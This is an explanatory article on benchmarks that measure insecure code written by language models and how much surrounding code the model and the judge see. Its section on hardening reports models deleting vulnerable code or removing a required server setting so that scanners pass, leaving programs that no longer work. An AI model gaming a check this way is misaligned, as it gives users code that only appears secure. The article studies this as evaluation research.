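# Benchmarks for insecure code written by language models, and how much surrounding code they take into account

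## What is being measured, and why does surrounding code matter?

Language models now write a large share of new software, and some of it is insecure. Insecure code can work correctly and still let an attacker crash the program or read private data. A secure-code benchmark is a standard set of programming tasks for measuring how often models write insecure code. Researchers give the same tasks to several models and check the resulting code for security flaws. The result is usually a percentage, which depends heavily on how the code is checked.

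Programs consist of functions, which are named blocks of code that call one another and pass values along. Whether a function is dangerous often depends on what other functions pass to it and which checks they have already made. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide how much existing code to give the model before it writes, and how much code to give the checker before it evaluates the result.

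### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Security researchers distinguish between weaknesses and vulnerabilities. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, arising from a weakness, that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Division by zero, for example, is a weakness numbered CWE-369. The catalogue's page on it, *CWE-369*, shows a short Java function that divides a total response time by a number of requests, and labels it bad code because the number of requests could be zero. The corrected version tests for zero first. The mistake usually causes a crash.

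A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one vulnerability in a real product. For example, CVE-2021-29599 refers to a division by zero in a machine-learning library. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and each vulnerability's public record should use CWE to classify its cause. One CWE entry can therefore cover many CVEs, and plenty of code with a catalogued weakness will never get a CVE because no attacker can reach it.

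The same rules describe a vulnerability as something that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". The policy is usually implicit, and MITRE locates it in the code itself or in the programmer's assumptions. This makes it hard to judge a piece of code on its own. For example, a function that returns a patient's record is fine if only the patient's doctor can call it, but the same function is a serious leak in a program where any visitor can call it.

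### One function, two programs

CVE-2021-29599 shows the problem in a few lines. The library is TensorFlow Lite, the version of Google's TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. The function belongs to an operation called Split, which cuts an array of numbers into equal pieces. In simplified form it does this:

```
ResizeOutputTensors(input_size, num_splits):
    if input_size % num_splits is not 0: stop with an error
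    slice_size = input_size / num_splits
    give every output the size slice_size
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division. With an input size of 12 and 3 splits, the remainder is 0 and each piece gets 4 numbers. With 5 splits, the remainder is 2 and the function correctly stops with an error. With 0 splits, the program crashes. The check can't prevent this because taking a remainder is itself a division, so it fails on zero just as the next line does. The security advisory, GitHub's *Division by zero in TFLite's implementation of Split* (2021), locates the error in both lines.

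Now take two invented callers, that is, functions that call this one:

```
SplitChecked(input_size, n):
    if n < 1: stop with an error
    ResizeOutputTensors(input_size, n)

SplitUnchecked(input_size, n):
    ResizeOutputTensors(input_size, n)
```

If SplitChecked is the only function that calls ResizeOutputTensors, num_splits can never be zero and the division is harmless. If SplitUnchecked also calls it, with n read from an untrusted file, the program has a vulnerability even though ResizeOutputTensors is unchanged. If SplitUnchecked is only ever used with n equal to 4, the program is safe again. Judging whether the division is safe therefore requires knowing where the value comes from as well as whether each caller checks it.

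Someone who read more of the real library could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the division was safe. The main library's documentation, TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.Split*, requires the number of splits to be at least 1, which suggests that it is never zero. But TensorFlow Lite loads its models from files, and an attacker can craft a model in which num_splits is 0, according to *CVE-2021-29599 Detail* (2021) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.5.0 and four older release lines. MITRE's CVE record, *Division by zero in TFLite's implementation of `Split`* (2021), gives it a low severity score of 2.5 out of 10, because the attack is local and difficult and has a limited effect on availability.

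Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) open *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* with this function and call such vulnerabilities context-dependent. They find that a single function rarely contains enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. The same problem occurs in static analysis, the examination of code without running it. Researchers in that field distinguish manifest bugs, which a tool can report without assuming anything about the callers, from latent bugs, which depend on a precondition. A precondition is something that has to be true when a function starts, such as "num_splits is at least 1". If programmers write the preconditions down next to the function, a tool can check each caller against them. Otherwise, the tool's user has to decide whether the bad value can ever reach the function.

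### A task, a model and a judge

Every benchmark of generated code has a task, a model that writes code for it, and a judge that assesses the code's security. The judge can be a static analyser (a program that searches code for insecure patterns or data flows without running it), an exploit test (an attack on the built program), another language model, or a person.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, ran a static analyser over open-source code to find insecure lines. In one set of tasks, they gave the model the ten lines before each insecure line and asked it to continue the code. The same analyser then checked the continuation for insecure coding practices. Bhatt and colleagues note that the analyser is not meant to establish specific vulnerabilities, so in CWE terms their benchmark counts weaknesses.

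Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, start from CVEs in real projects. For each task, they remove the vulnerable lines, describe what the missing code should do without mentioning any attack or defence, and have a model write it. They then build the whole project with the new code, test its ordinary behaviour, and attack it with an exploit that worked on the original. A failure means that the attack works on a particular program, which is a much more specific finding than an insecure pattern. Both benchmarks can produce a figure for "insecure code", but the two figures would mean different things.

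Related experiments test detectors, which are models or tools that check code for vulnerabilities. Researchers give the detector existing code instead of asking a model to write new code. These experiments are relevant to the benchmarks because a benchmark can use a detector to judge the code a model writes, and because the experiments show how much code a judge needs to see.

The generation context is the existing code that the writing model receives, and the analysis context is the code that the judge or detector receives. A benchmark can supply a lot of one and very little of the other. In one of Yu and colleagues' conditions, the model gets only the file with the gap in it, but the exploit runs against the complete program, so any check elsewhere on the attack's path affects the verdict. *A.S.E* (2025), which also removes vulnerable code from real repositories, puts context extracted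 from the project into the prompt. A benchmark of that kind could still pass only the new function to a judge, so the verdict would depend on assumptions about the callers.

Showing too little surrounding code to the model causes a different error from showing too little to the judge. A model that has to write the Split function without seeing its callers may leave out a zero check that the program needs, which makes the code worse. If the model can see that every caller rules out zero, it may sensibly leave the check out, but a judge that receives only the function may then report a vulnerability that does not exist. The final percentage counts both cases as vulnerable code, even though the code in the second case is fine.

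More generation context is not always better either, since a model can imitate what it receives. Yu and colleagues mark two kinds of existing code in their projects. A safeguard is code that enforces or defines a security rule, such as a bounds check or a permission check. An insecure exemplar handles the same untrusted input without the needed guard, and an attacker could exploit it in the same way. For a model writing Split, a neighbouring operation that rejects a zero divisor would be a safeguard, while one that divides without checking for zero would be an insecure exemplar.

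### How much code is "surrounding"?

Language models process text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues the median project has 86,000 lines of code and 1.1 million tokens, or roughly 13 tokens a line. Applying that rate to some plausible sizes gives a rough scale:

| Amount of code | Illustrative size | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines | 10 lines | 130 |
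| One function | 50 lines | 640 |
| One file | 300 lines | 3,800 |
| A function with its callers and callees | 12 functions of 50 lines | 7,700 |
| A repository (a project's complete code base) | 86,000 lines | 1,100,000 |

Callees are the functions that a given function calls. Callers and callees have their own row because they are often in other files. A whole file can therefore lack the one check that matters, even when a few hundred well-chosen lines would include it.

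The largest jump is to the last row. Yu and colleagues limited most of their methods for choosing context to 8,000 tokens on top of the file being completed. In another condition, they included as much of the repository as would fit in a window of 128,000 tokens, the most that the smallest of their models can take at once. This averaged about 118,000 tokens of content, around a ninth of the median project, and only 6% of their projects would have fitted whole. The gap the model had to fill had a median length of ten lines, so a person or program has to choose which parts of the other 86,000 lines to include.

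### Measuring detectors

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are actually vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and lies closer to the lower of the two.

None of these shows whether a detector can tell a flaw from its repair. For that, researchers use pairs, each made of a vulnerable function and its patched version. *Let the Trial Begin* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes, following PrimeVul, a dataset with such pairs: the detector gets both versions right, calls both vulnerable, calls both safe, or gets them exactly the wrong way round. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both right. Here are three imaginary detectors on 100 pairs, with invented counts:

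| Detector | Both right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Has some skill | 45 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 75% | 60% | 67% | 45% |

The detector that flags everything has the same F1 as the one with some skill. *AEGIS* (2026) makes the same point about PrimeVul's balanced test set, where flagging all 435 vulnerable and all 435 patched functions would give an F1 of 0.67 but be useless in practice. Paired accuracy separates the two detectors. Its baseline for random guessing is 25%. *AEGIS* also reports a variant that subtracts the share of reversed pairs, which gives the coin-flipper a score of zero and the third detector 40%.

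The amount of surrounding code a detector receives limits the paired accuracy it can reach. If the maintainers of Split had fixed it by adding a check to a caller, the function itself would be identical before and after the fix, and no detector that received only the function could have labelled both versions correctly.

Precision and recall also apply to a benchmark's judge, and Bhatt and colleagues measured both for their analyser against their own hand-made labels. The share of programs that a judge flags equals the true share of insecure programs, multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If 300 of 1,000 programs are insecure, and a judge flags 240 of them plus 60 secure ones, its total of 300 is correct even though a fifth of its flags are wrong and it missed 60 insecure programs. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to estimate a model's overall rate of insecure code but too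 unreliable to assess individual programs.

### Measuring the code that models write

For benchmarks that run the generated code, Yu and colleagues sort each attempt into one of four outcomes. The project may fail to build, or it may build but fail a functional test, which checks that the code does what it is supposed to do. If it passes every functional test, it is correct but exploitable when the exploit succeeds, and counts as secure when the exploit has no effect.

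The functional pass rate is the share of all attempts that pass the functional tests. The secure pass rate is the share of all attempts that pass both the functional tests and the security check. If 10 of 100 attempts do not build, 30 fail a functional test, 25 are correct but exploitable, and 35 are correct and secure, the functional pass rate is 60% and the secure pass rate is 35%. Requiring both prevents a model from scoring well with code that rejects every input, which is very hard to attack but fails the functional tests.

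The secure pass rate can rise simply because a model writes working code more often. Suppose a second model has a functional pass rate of 80% and a secure pass rate of 40%. It beats the first model on both, yet half of its working code is exploitable, compared with 42% for the first. Someone who ships whatever passes the functional tests would be slightly safer with the first model, despite its lower secure pass rate. "Secure" also means only that the code withstood the attack the benchmark ran, and the same code may have other vulnerabilities.

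A benchmark that only scans code does not measure whether the code works. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, define the pass rate as the share of outputs in which their analyser finds no insecure practice. A 70% pass rate on their benchmark is therefore not comparable to a 70% secure pass rate on a benchmark that also tests function.

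## How does a benchmark score insecure code from a ten-line prompt?

The method of giving a model a short piece of code and scanning what it adds dates from 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. For *Asleep at the Keyboard*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and had Copilot complete them. In each program, a careless completion would contain a particular weakness, usually one from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. They requested up to 25 suggestions per program, added each one to its program, and discarded results that did not compile. About 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

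The main part of the study used 54 unfinished programs in C and Python, three for each of 18 CWEs. Copilot's suggestions produced 1,084 valid programs, of which 477 (44%) contained the weakness being tested. The rate was 50% for C and 38% for Python. The other 35 unfinished programs varied the prompt for a single database task or asked for hardware designs.

The researchers checked the programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, and inspected them by hand where CodeQL could not check for the weakness. They checked each program only for the one weakness it targeted, so a completion with only some other flaw counted as safe. They did not test whether the code worked, and they excluded any weakness that cannot be recognised from a single file.

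Some suggestions relied on code that the judge could not inspect. One task involved a web page that greets a visitor by name. If the page inserts the name unchanged, an attacker can supply a script as the name and have it run in someone else's browser. This is called cross-site scripting. Copilot's top suggestion passed the name to a separate function that might or might not have neutralised such scripts. Pearce and colleagues gave code like this the benefit of the doubt and counted it as not vulnerable.

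CodeQL could also err by flagging code that nobody could exploit. In another task, Copilot had to convert three random numbers to text, and its top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each. CodeQL flagged this because a number of that type can take up to 47 characters. But these numbers came from C's `rand` function, which returns at most 2,147,483,647 on the researchers' Linux machine. With six decimal places, that takes 17 characters, so the text always fits and nobody can exploit the code as it stands. The code still has a weakness, because a later edit could give it larger numbers. Pearce and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the weaknesses could be exploited.

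The study also contains an early hint that the code in a prompt affects how secure the completion is. When the researchers asked for code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 completions contained a password or similar credential. When they added a few lines to the prompt that loaded the database credentials from the system's settings, only 1 of 22 did. This is a single pair of prompts, but the difference is large.

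### How CyberSecEval makes its tests

Writing test programs by hand is slow, so Bhatt and colleagues automated the work in CyberSecEval, Meta's December 2023 benchmark, with their own static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector. It has 189 patterns for 50 CWEs in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Some patterns are plain text searches, and others use the pattern-matching tools weggli and Semgrep. The detector can process incomplete code, which matters because models often stop in the middle of a function.

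CyberSecEval's autocomplete tests prompt the model under test with the ten lines before a flagged line. A typical flagged line is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the destination. The benchmark's instruct tests use the same flagged lines. A language model is given the flagged line and the code around it, and writes an English instruction for code that does the same thing, such as "Write me code to parse a CSV file in C". The model under test receives only this instruction.

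The instruction can omit whatever made the original code risky. The later benchmark *SeCodePLT* (2024) criticises its predecessors' automatically written tasks as low-quality and sometimes off-topic.

Bhatt and colleagues calculate a pass rate for each kind of test and one for both together:

```
autocomplete pass rate = autocomplete tests passed / autocomplete tests
instruct pass rate     = instruct tests passed / instruct tests
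overall pass rate      = all tests passed / all tests
```

Meta's results on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, cover 227 autocomplete tests and 227 instruct tests in C. The detector flagged 68 of the autocomplete responses from CodeLlama-13b-instruct, one of Meta's coding models, and 89 of its instruct responses. Its autocomplete pass rate was therefore 159/227, or 70%, and its instruct pass rate was 138/227, or 61%. The combined pass rate was 297/454, or 65%.

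The form of the prompt made an even bigger difference in C#, where the detector flagged 17% of the same model's autocomplete responses and 31% of its instruct responses, possibly because an instruction draws a longer answer, with more lines for a pattern to match. The overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. The same data on Hugging Face includes 351 tests of each kind in Python and 204 in Rust, so Python has 1.7 times the weight of Rust.

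### What text does the detector receive?

Meta publishes the benchmark's code and documentation in its PurpleLlama repository. The page on this test, *Secure Code Benchmark*, describes scoring as using the detector for "evaluating each response". The response is the text the model returns, which includes the ten lines of the prompt only if the model repeats them.

This can change the verdict. Take an invented case in which the first two lines below belong to the prompt and the model adds the third:

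```
char name[32];
if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return -1;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The second line stops the function if the input is too long, so the copy in the third line is safe. A detector that receives only the third line can't determine this, because that line shows neither the size of `name` nor the length check. A rule against `strcpy` will flag the line, and the model will fail the test even though its code is safe.

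QCRI's *AutoComplete* describes the Qatar Computing Research Institute's version of the test, which joins the model's code to the code in the prompt before scanning it, instead of scoring the response alone. A rule can then take account of the check in the second line, if it was written to do so. But the prompt may already contain an insecure line, which could then be counted against the model. Pearce and colleagues avoided this by making sure that none of their unfinished programs contained the weakness from the start, but code taken automatically from real projects may contain it.

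Even the joined version leaves out almost all of the original project, including any check in a caller or just twelve lines above the gap. So CyberSecEval's autocomplete test has a very small generation context and an analysis context no larger.

In effect, the test rewards code that is safe wherever someone puts it. A model can pass the example above by using a copying function with a size limit, whether or not a check exists elsewhere. This standard is reasonable because programmers move code around and later edits remove checks. But it measures how often a model follows cautious habits, not how many exploitable programs would result. That number could be much lower if the surrounding projects already have the checks, or higher if the benchmark's patterns miss the dangerous flaws.

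### One set of rules for finding and scoring

CyberSecEval uses the same detector to choose its tests and to mark them. This is circular, but there is a sensible reason for it. Most lines of code have little to do with security, so ten lines picked at random would rarely lead up to a decision that affects it. Choosing tests with the detector ensures that each prompt leads up to code that a real programmer wrote and the detector flagged as insecure. Pearce and colleagues achieved the same thing by hand.

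A model that writes insecure code in 30% of this benchmark's tests could do so much less often in ordinary work, because the tests come from places where somebody had already used an insecure practice. The benchmark can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

The detector's mistakes also carry over from creating the tests to marking the answers. If a rule wrongly flags a harmless line in an open-source project, that line becomes a test, and a model that writes the same line fails. If the detector has no rule for a type of flaw, no test targets it, and a model that introduces it while completing another test passes. Adding rules would fix particular gaps, but any new rule would affect both the tests and the marking.

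To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 completions in each language by hand, 400 in all, and compared their labels with the detector's. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. The high precision is good evidence that the flagged completions do contain insecure practices. Recall could be lower on a wider range of code, because all the labelled completions came from tests that the detector had selected, where flaws of a type it can't recognise are probably rarer.

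### How much does detector error change the result?

Suppose a model writes 1,000 completions and 300 are insecure. The detector has a recall of 79%, so it finds 237 of them. Its precision is 96%, so those 237 are 96% of the completions it flags, which total about 247.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 237 | 63 | 300 |
| Secure | 10 | 690 | 700 |
| Total | 247 | 753 | 1,000 |

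The benchmark would report that about 25% of the completions are insecure, when the true figure is 30%. Multiplying the reported share by precision and dividing by recall corrects the error: 24.7% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79 = 30%. Bhatt and colleagues reported an average of 30% over their test cases, which the same correction raises to about 36%.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately the validation measured recall. If about 30% of the 400 labelled completions were insecure, the recall estimate is based on roughly 120 cases and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A recall of 72% would put the corrected average at 40%, and 86% would put it at about 33%. Figures for single languages are much less certain. With 50 completions per language, perhaps 15 of them insecure, one more missed flaw lowers the recall estimate by 7 points.

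The detector's precision also depends on the model being tested. In the table, the detector wrongly flags 10 of 700 secure completions, or 1.4%. If it had the same error rates on a safer model that wrote only 100 insecure completions in 1,000, it would find 79 of those and wrongly flag about 13 secure ones. Its precision would drop to 86%. The reported rate of insecure code would still be 9.2%, close to the true 10%, because the 13 false flags would offset most of the 21 missed completions.

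Comparisons between models have a different problem, because the detector may find some models' mistakes more reliably than others'. For example, two models might each write 300 insecure completions, but the second model's flaws might match the patterns less well, so that recall is 60% instead of 79%. The detector would find 180 of the second model's flaws and, with the same 10 wrong flags, give it a rate of 19%. The first model's rate would be 25%, so the second would seem clearly safer although they are equally insecure. Bhatt and colleagues validated the detector by language, which would not reveal such a difference between models.

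The problem is more serious if a developer uses the detector to improve a model's output. Meta offers it for that purpose in *CodeShield*, a filter that can block insecure code before it reaches the programmer. Applied to the 1,000 completions in the table, the filter would remove the 247 flagged ones. Of the 753 left, 63 would still be insecure, or about 8%, down from 30%. But the same detector would flag none of them, so the benchmark score would be perfect.

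### Did better programmers write less secure code?

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT family, and all of them produced insecure code. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which the researchers describe as the most capable coding model they tested, failed 25% of the tests. Models that were better at coding tended to do worse on security. The researchers suggest that a model that learns more from its training data also learns more of the insecure habits in it.

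The evidence for this depends on how Bhatt and colleagues measured coding ability. CyberSecEval does not run the code, so they used BLEU, a score based on the short sequences of words or symbols that two texts share. They compared each model's code with the original open-source code from which the test came.

That original code contains the flagged line, so a model that reproduces it exactly gets the highest possible BLEU score but fails the security test. A safe alternative passes the security test but gets a lower BLEU score because it differs from the original. Some of the apparent conflict between ability and security therefore comes from measuring ability with BLEU. This effect might be small, depending on how much of the reference text the insecure line makes up.

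Memorisation could have the same effect. Bhatt and colleagues warn that models may have seen the open-source code behind the tests during training. A model that had memorised a file would match the original closely and repeat its flaw, without being better at programming in general. There is little sign in the scores that this happened often. CodeLlama-13b-instruct had a BLEU score of about 15 out of 100 on the C autocomplete tests and 10 on the instruct tests, according to the data on Hugging Face, so most of its code looked little like the original. But a low BLEU score is also a poor guide to whether the code was any good, since there are many correct ways to write the same function. A benchmark that runs the code can test directly whether it works.

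The finding that all seven models often used insecure practices is fairly well supported, because the detector's precision is high and counting the insecure code it misses would only raise the rate. The claim that skill makes models write less secure code needs a better measure of skill to support it.

### Later versions and the results in 2026

Meta has since expanded the benchmark considerably but kept this test. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) kept the autocomplete and instruct tests with the same definitions and added tests of other risks, such as whether hidden instructions in a text can hijack a model and whether a model can exploit vulnerable programs. The new parts of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) concern attacks, including automated social engineering and autonomous hacking. Meta still lists both original tests in its documentation.

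Veracode publishes results for newer models more regularly than any other source. The company sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written code needs checking. Its tests are also short and scored by static analysis, and they cover four languages and four types of flaw. The prompts do not mention security.

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. Models passed 63% of the tests in Python but only 30% in Java. Nearly all the code compiled, but that does not mean it did what the user asked.

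Veracode's results do not show the pattern that Bhatt and colleagues found. Models specialised in coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, while the largest models, at 53%, did slightly better than smaller ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the rest. These averages can't all describe the same set of models, because if every model is either specialised or general-purpose, the overall average must be between 51% and 52%, not 56%. The release does not explain the discrepancy, which is as large as most of the differences that Veracode draws conclusions from.

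Veracode (2026) reports that the average then rose to 62% in October, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode called this the first meaningful gain since 2025 and gave the previous high as 68%. But it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the record rose by one point at most.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) used 80 tasks in July. If the October test had the same number and each model attempted each task once, scores of 73% and 68% would mean about 58 and 54 tasks passed, and the margin of error on a single model's score would be around 10 points. The average over many models is more stable, but the July and October tests used different sets of models.

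Most of the six-point gain in October came from log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the results by category, and the other three changed too little to explain the rise in the average. The pass rate for weak cryptography stayed at 87%. For SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command, it rose from 83% to 84%, and for cross-site scripting it rose from 15% to 18%.

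The gap between 87% and 18% is related to how much of the program a judge needs to see. Weak cryptography is often visible in a single line that names an outdated algorithm. SQL injection is usually visible in how the program assembles the command. To assess cross-site scripting, the judge needs to know where the text came from and whether another part of the program will neutralise it before it reaches the page. A short test contains little of that information, so the result depends heavily on what the judge assumes.

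Pearce and colleagues found cross-site scripting in 12 of 63 programs written by Copilot, or 19%. Five years later, Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure* (2026) reports that models failed to prevent it 85% of the time. Models are unlikely to have become four times worse at this. The tasks and languages differ, and Pearce and colleagues counted a page as safe if a function outside the snippet might have cleaned the text. Many of the same programs would have failed if the cleaning had to appear in the model's own code.

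## What changes when a benchmark runs the code instead of scanning it?

An empty function contains no insecure lines, so a scanner will pass it. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, show how this can distort a security score. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open coding model, write a Python function that creates files with a random number in each. The function worked, but it built a directory from an unchecked name, which could let an attacker reach folders that should be off limits. They then repeated the task with CodeGuard+, a technique that steers a model towards secure code. This time the model produced only the import lines and the function's declaration, which a scanner would count as an improvement even though the function does nothing.

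Running the code doesn't by itself stop a benchmark from counting broken code as secure, because attacks also fail against a program that rejects every input or never starts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write complete server applications and automated attacks contact them over a network. Each server needs a setting that lets it accept connections from outside its own container, but the static analyser Semgrep has a rule against that setting. When the researchers passed Semgrep's warnings to the models during code generation, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task.

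With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a recent open-weight model, attacks succeeded on 32% of the applications without the warnings and 22% with them. The functional pass rate also fell, from 66% to 48%, because nothing could connect to many of the servers, and the secure pass rate fell from 39% to 29%. The attack figure alone would have made the warnings look helpful.

The functional tests need checking as well. Yu and colleagues ran theirs on code that rejects everything, and had to strengthen the tests for six of their 145 tasks before that code failed all of them.

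### Hardening by deletion

Dai and colleagues examined four techniques for making models write more secure code. CodeGuard+ changes how the model picks each token and adds security advice to the prompt. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and insecure examples. PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds nothing wrong with the result. They measured security and functionality on the same programs, whereas earlier evaluations had usually used a different set of tasks for each. The tasks came from two collections of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. BigCodeBench comes with functional tests, and the other collection is a version of *SeCodePLT* for which they generated tests themselves.

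With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised the share of programs in which the analyser Bandit found no problems from 75% to 85%, but lowered the functional pass rate from 51% to 32%. The secure pass rate, which required passing all the functional tests and a clean result from three analysers, fell from 32% to 24%.

Dai and colleagues inspected DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's output on BigCodeBench to find out what had happened to the lost programs. Across the four techniques, they found 183 cases where a working but insecure program had turned into one that passed the analysers but no longer worked. In about 143 of these, the technique had removed the vulnerable code. A few of the others were gibberish, such as the word "task" over and over. PromSec also broke 70% of the same model's programs that had originally been both working and secure.

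*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for SafeCoder on its own benchmark, CWEval. SafeCoder cut the functional pass rate of Meta's CodeLlama-7b from 31% to 15% and its secure pass rate from 14% to 7%. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose only from 45% to 48%. By contrast, separate tests by SafeCoder's developers had shown a large gain in security with no loss of functionality.

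Most of the models in these experiments are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and newer hardening techniques may well do better. But the mistake in the evaluations would be just as easy to make with a newer model.

### One task from prompt to verdict

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWEs. Each task asks for a single function. Peng and colleagues wrote functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions for every task. One solution is secure and passes all the tests, and another is insecure and passes only the functional tests. The insecure solution shows that a programmer could plausibly accept code with the flaw, and the secure one shows that avoiding the flaw doesn't require giving up any of the function's behaviour.

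One of the weaknesses is log injection. The model receives part of a source file, with the available imports, the function's signature and a comment describing what it should do. Nothing in it mentions security. In simplified form, with an invented name, the prompt might look like this:

```
def log_message(msg):
    """Add the message to the log file, with the current time."""
```

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models and found that in Python they typically write the message into the log unchanged, in a line like this one:

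```
    log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

A functional test calls the function with an ordinary message and checks that the message turns up in the log. This code passes. The security test then calls the same function with a message that contains a line break, followed by text in the format of a log entry. With an invented attack, the log now reads:

```
[10:42:07] Received: hello
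[10:42:07] Received: administrator approved the payment
```

Anyone reading the log sees two messages, although only one arrived. The code is therefore correct but exploitable. Removing line breaks from the message before logging it would fix the problem, and the functional tests would still pass.

A static analyser may have trouble detecting this flaw because it comes from a missing step, and the insecure line looks like any other line that writes to a file. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that analysers are good at flagging dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Peng and colleagues give another example, a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks of web addresses, which looks for a few specific ways of comparing text. The rule misses the same flaw when the code is written slightly differently, and it also flags a secure version. A test that runs the function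 checks its behaviour, however the code is written.

But testing a single function still requires an assumption about its callers, just as scanning does. Here the test is the only caller, and it passes the attack straight in, like SplitUnchecked in the earlier example of the Split function. In a real project, a caller or the logging library might remove the line breaks. Peng and colleagues address this by making the danger part of the task specification, for example by stating that a value comes from a user. The verdict is then fair for the task as specified, but it still describes a function that nothing else in the program protects.

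### From ten lines to a complete specification

Peng and colleagues designed CWEval partly in response to CyberSecEval, which prompts a model with either the ten lines preceding some vulnerable code or a model-written summary of that code. Their main complaint is that neither clearly specifies what the new code should do, so nobody can write functional tests for the task, and a model could pass by doing nothing.

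When they tried to reproduce CyberSecEval's findings, they also found that its detector flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, or 29%. The detector had trouble processing the samples because they are fragments with missing definitions and incomplete syntax. This result is hard to reconcile with the 79% recall that Bhatt and colleagues measured by hand, but the two figures could both be right, since the 29% is for the original samples and the 79% is for models' completions. If so, the detector is much worse at recognising the flaws the tests were built from than flaws in the models' answers, which would be odd. At the least, the 29% shows how much a scanner's result can depend on the code around a line, even when the line stays the same.

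Every model that Peng and colleagues tested on CWEval often wrote code that worked but failed the security tests. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a functional pass rate of 81% and a secure pass rate of 50%. Most models did slightly better when the prompt included a sentence asking for secure code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's secure pass rate rose from 43% to 47%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 40% to 37%.

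Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with successive generations of models, covering 380,800 programs in all. Among the newest flagship models they tested, the gap between the functional pass rate and the secure pass rate ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model family had narrowed the gap significantly on at least one measure, but none had closed it.

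Models can improve even when the gap barely changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a functional pass rate of 69% and a gap of 31 points, so about 45% of its working programs were exploitable. Two years later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a functional pass rate of 94% and a gap of 28 points, so about 30% of its working programs were exploitable. A programmer who accepts any program that works is now about a third less likely to accept an exploitable one.

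The improvement is uneven. Nearly all models still fail the tasks on log injection and HTTP response splitting, a similar flaw in which line breaks let an attacker take control of a web server's reply. Some newer models also introduce flaws that their predecessors avoided. When asked for a text search, older models wrote a plain one, but several new flagships treat the user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. An attacker can then supply a pattern that takes the program an extremely long time to evaluate.

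The libraries available to the model also affect how often its code is insecure. In one group of tasks, which involved checking the signature on a login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues traced this to the Python library, which refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm. The insecure programs in the other languages checked the signature but accepted several algorithms. In Python, existing code had already dealt with this danger, so the models didn't have to account for it.

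### Larger programs

*SeCodePLT* gets closer to real software in its C and C++ tasks. It has models rewrite vulnerable functions from open-source projects, then puts each new function back, rebuilds the project and runs the input that triggered the original flaw. Its functional tests come from running large numbers of automatically varied inputs through the patched program and keeping those that didn't crash it.

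The model writing the code receives the definitions of the functions and global variables that the missing function uses. In one task, for example, the missing function checks the dimensions of a photograph from a Nikon camera before decoding it. It has to make sure that the width is an even number and not zero. The need for an even width is apparent only from the decompression code, so a model that doesn't see that code would have to guess it.

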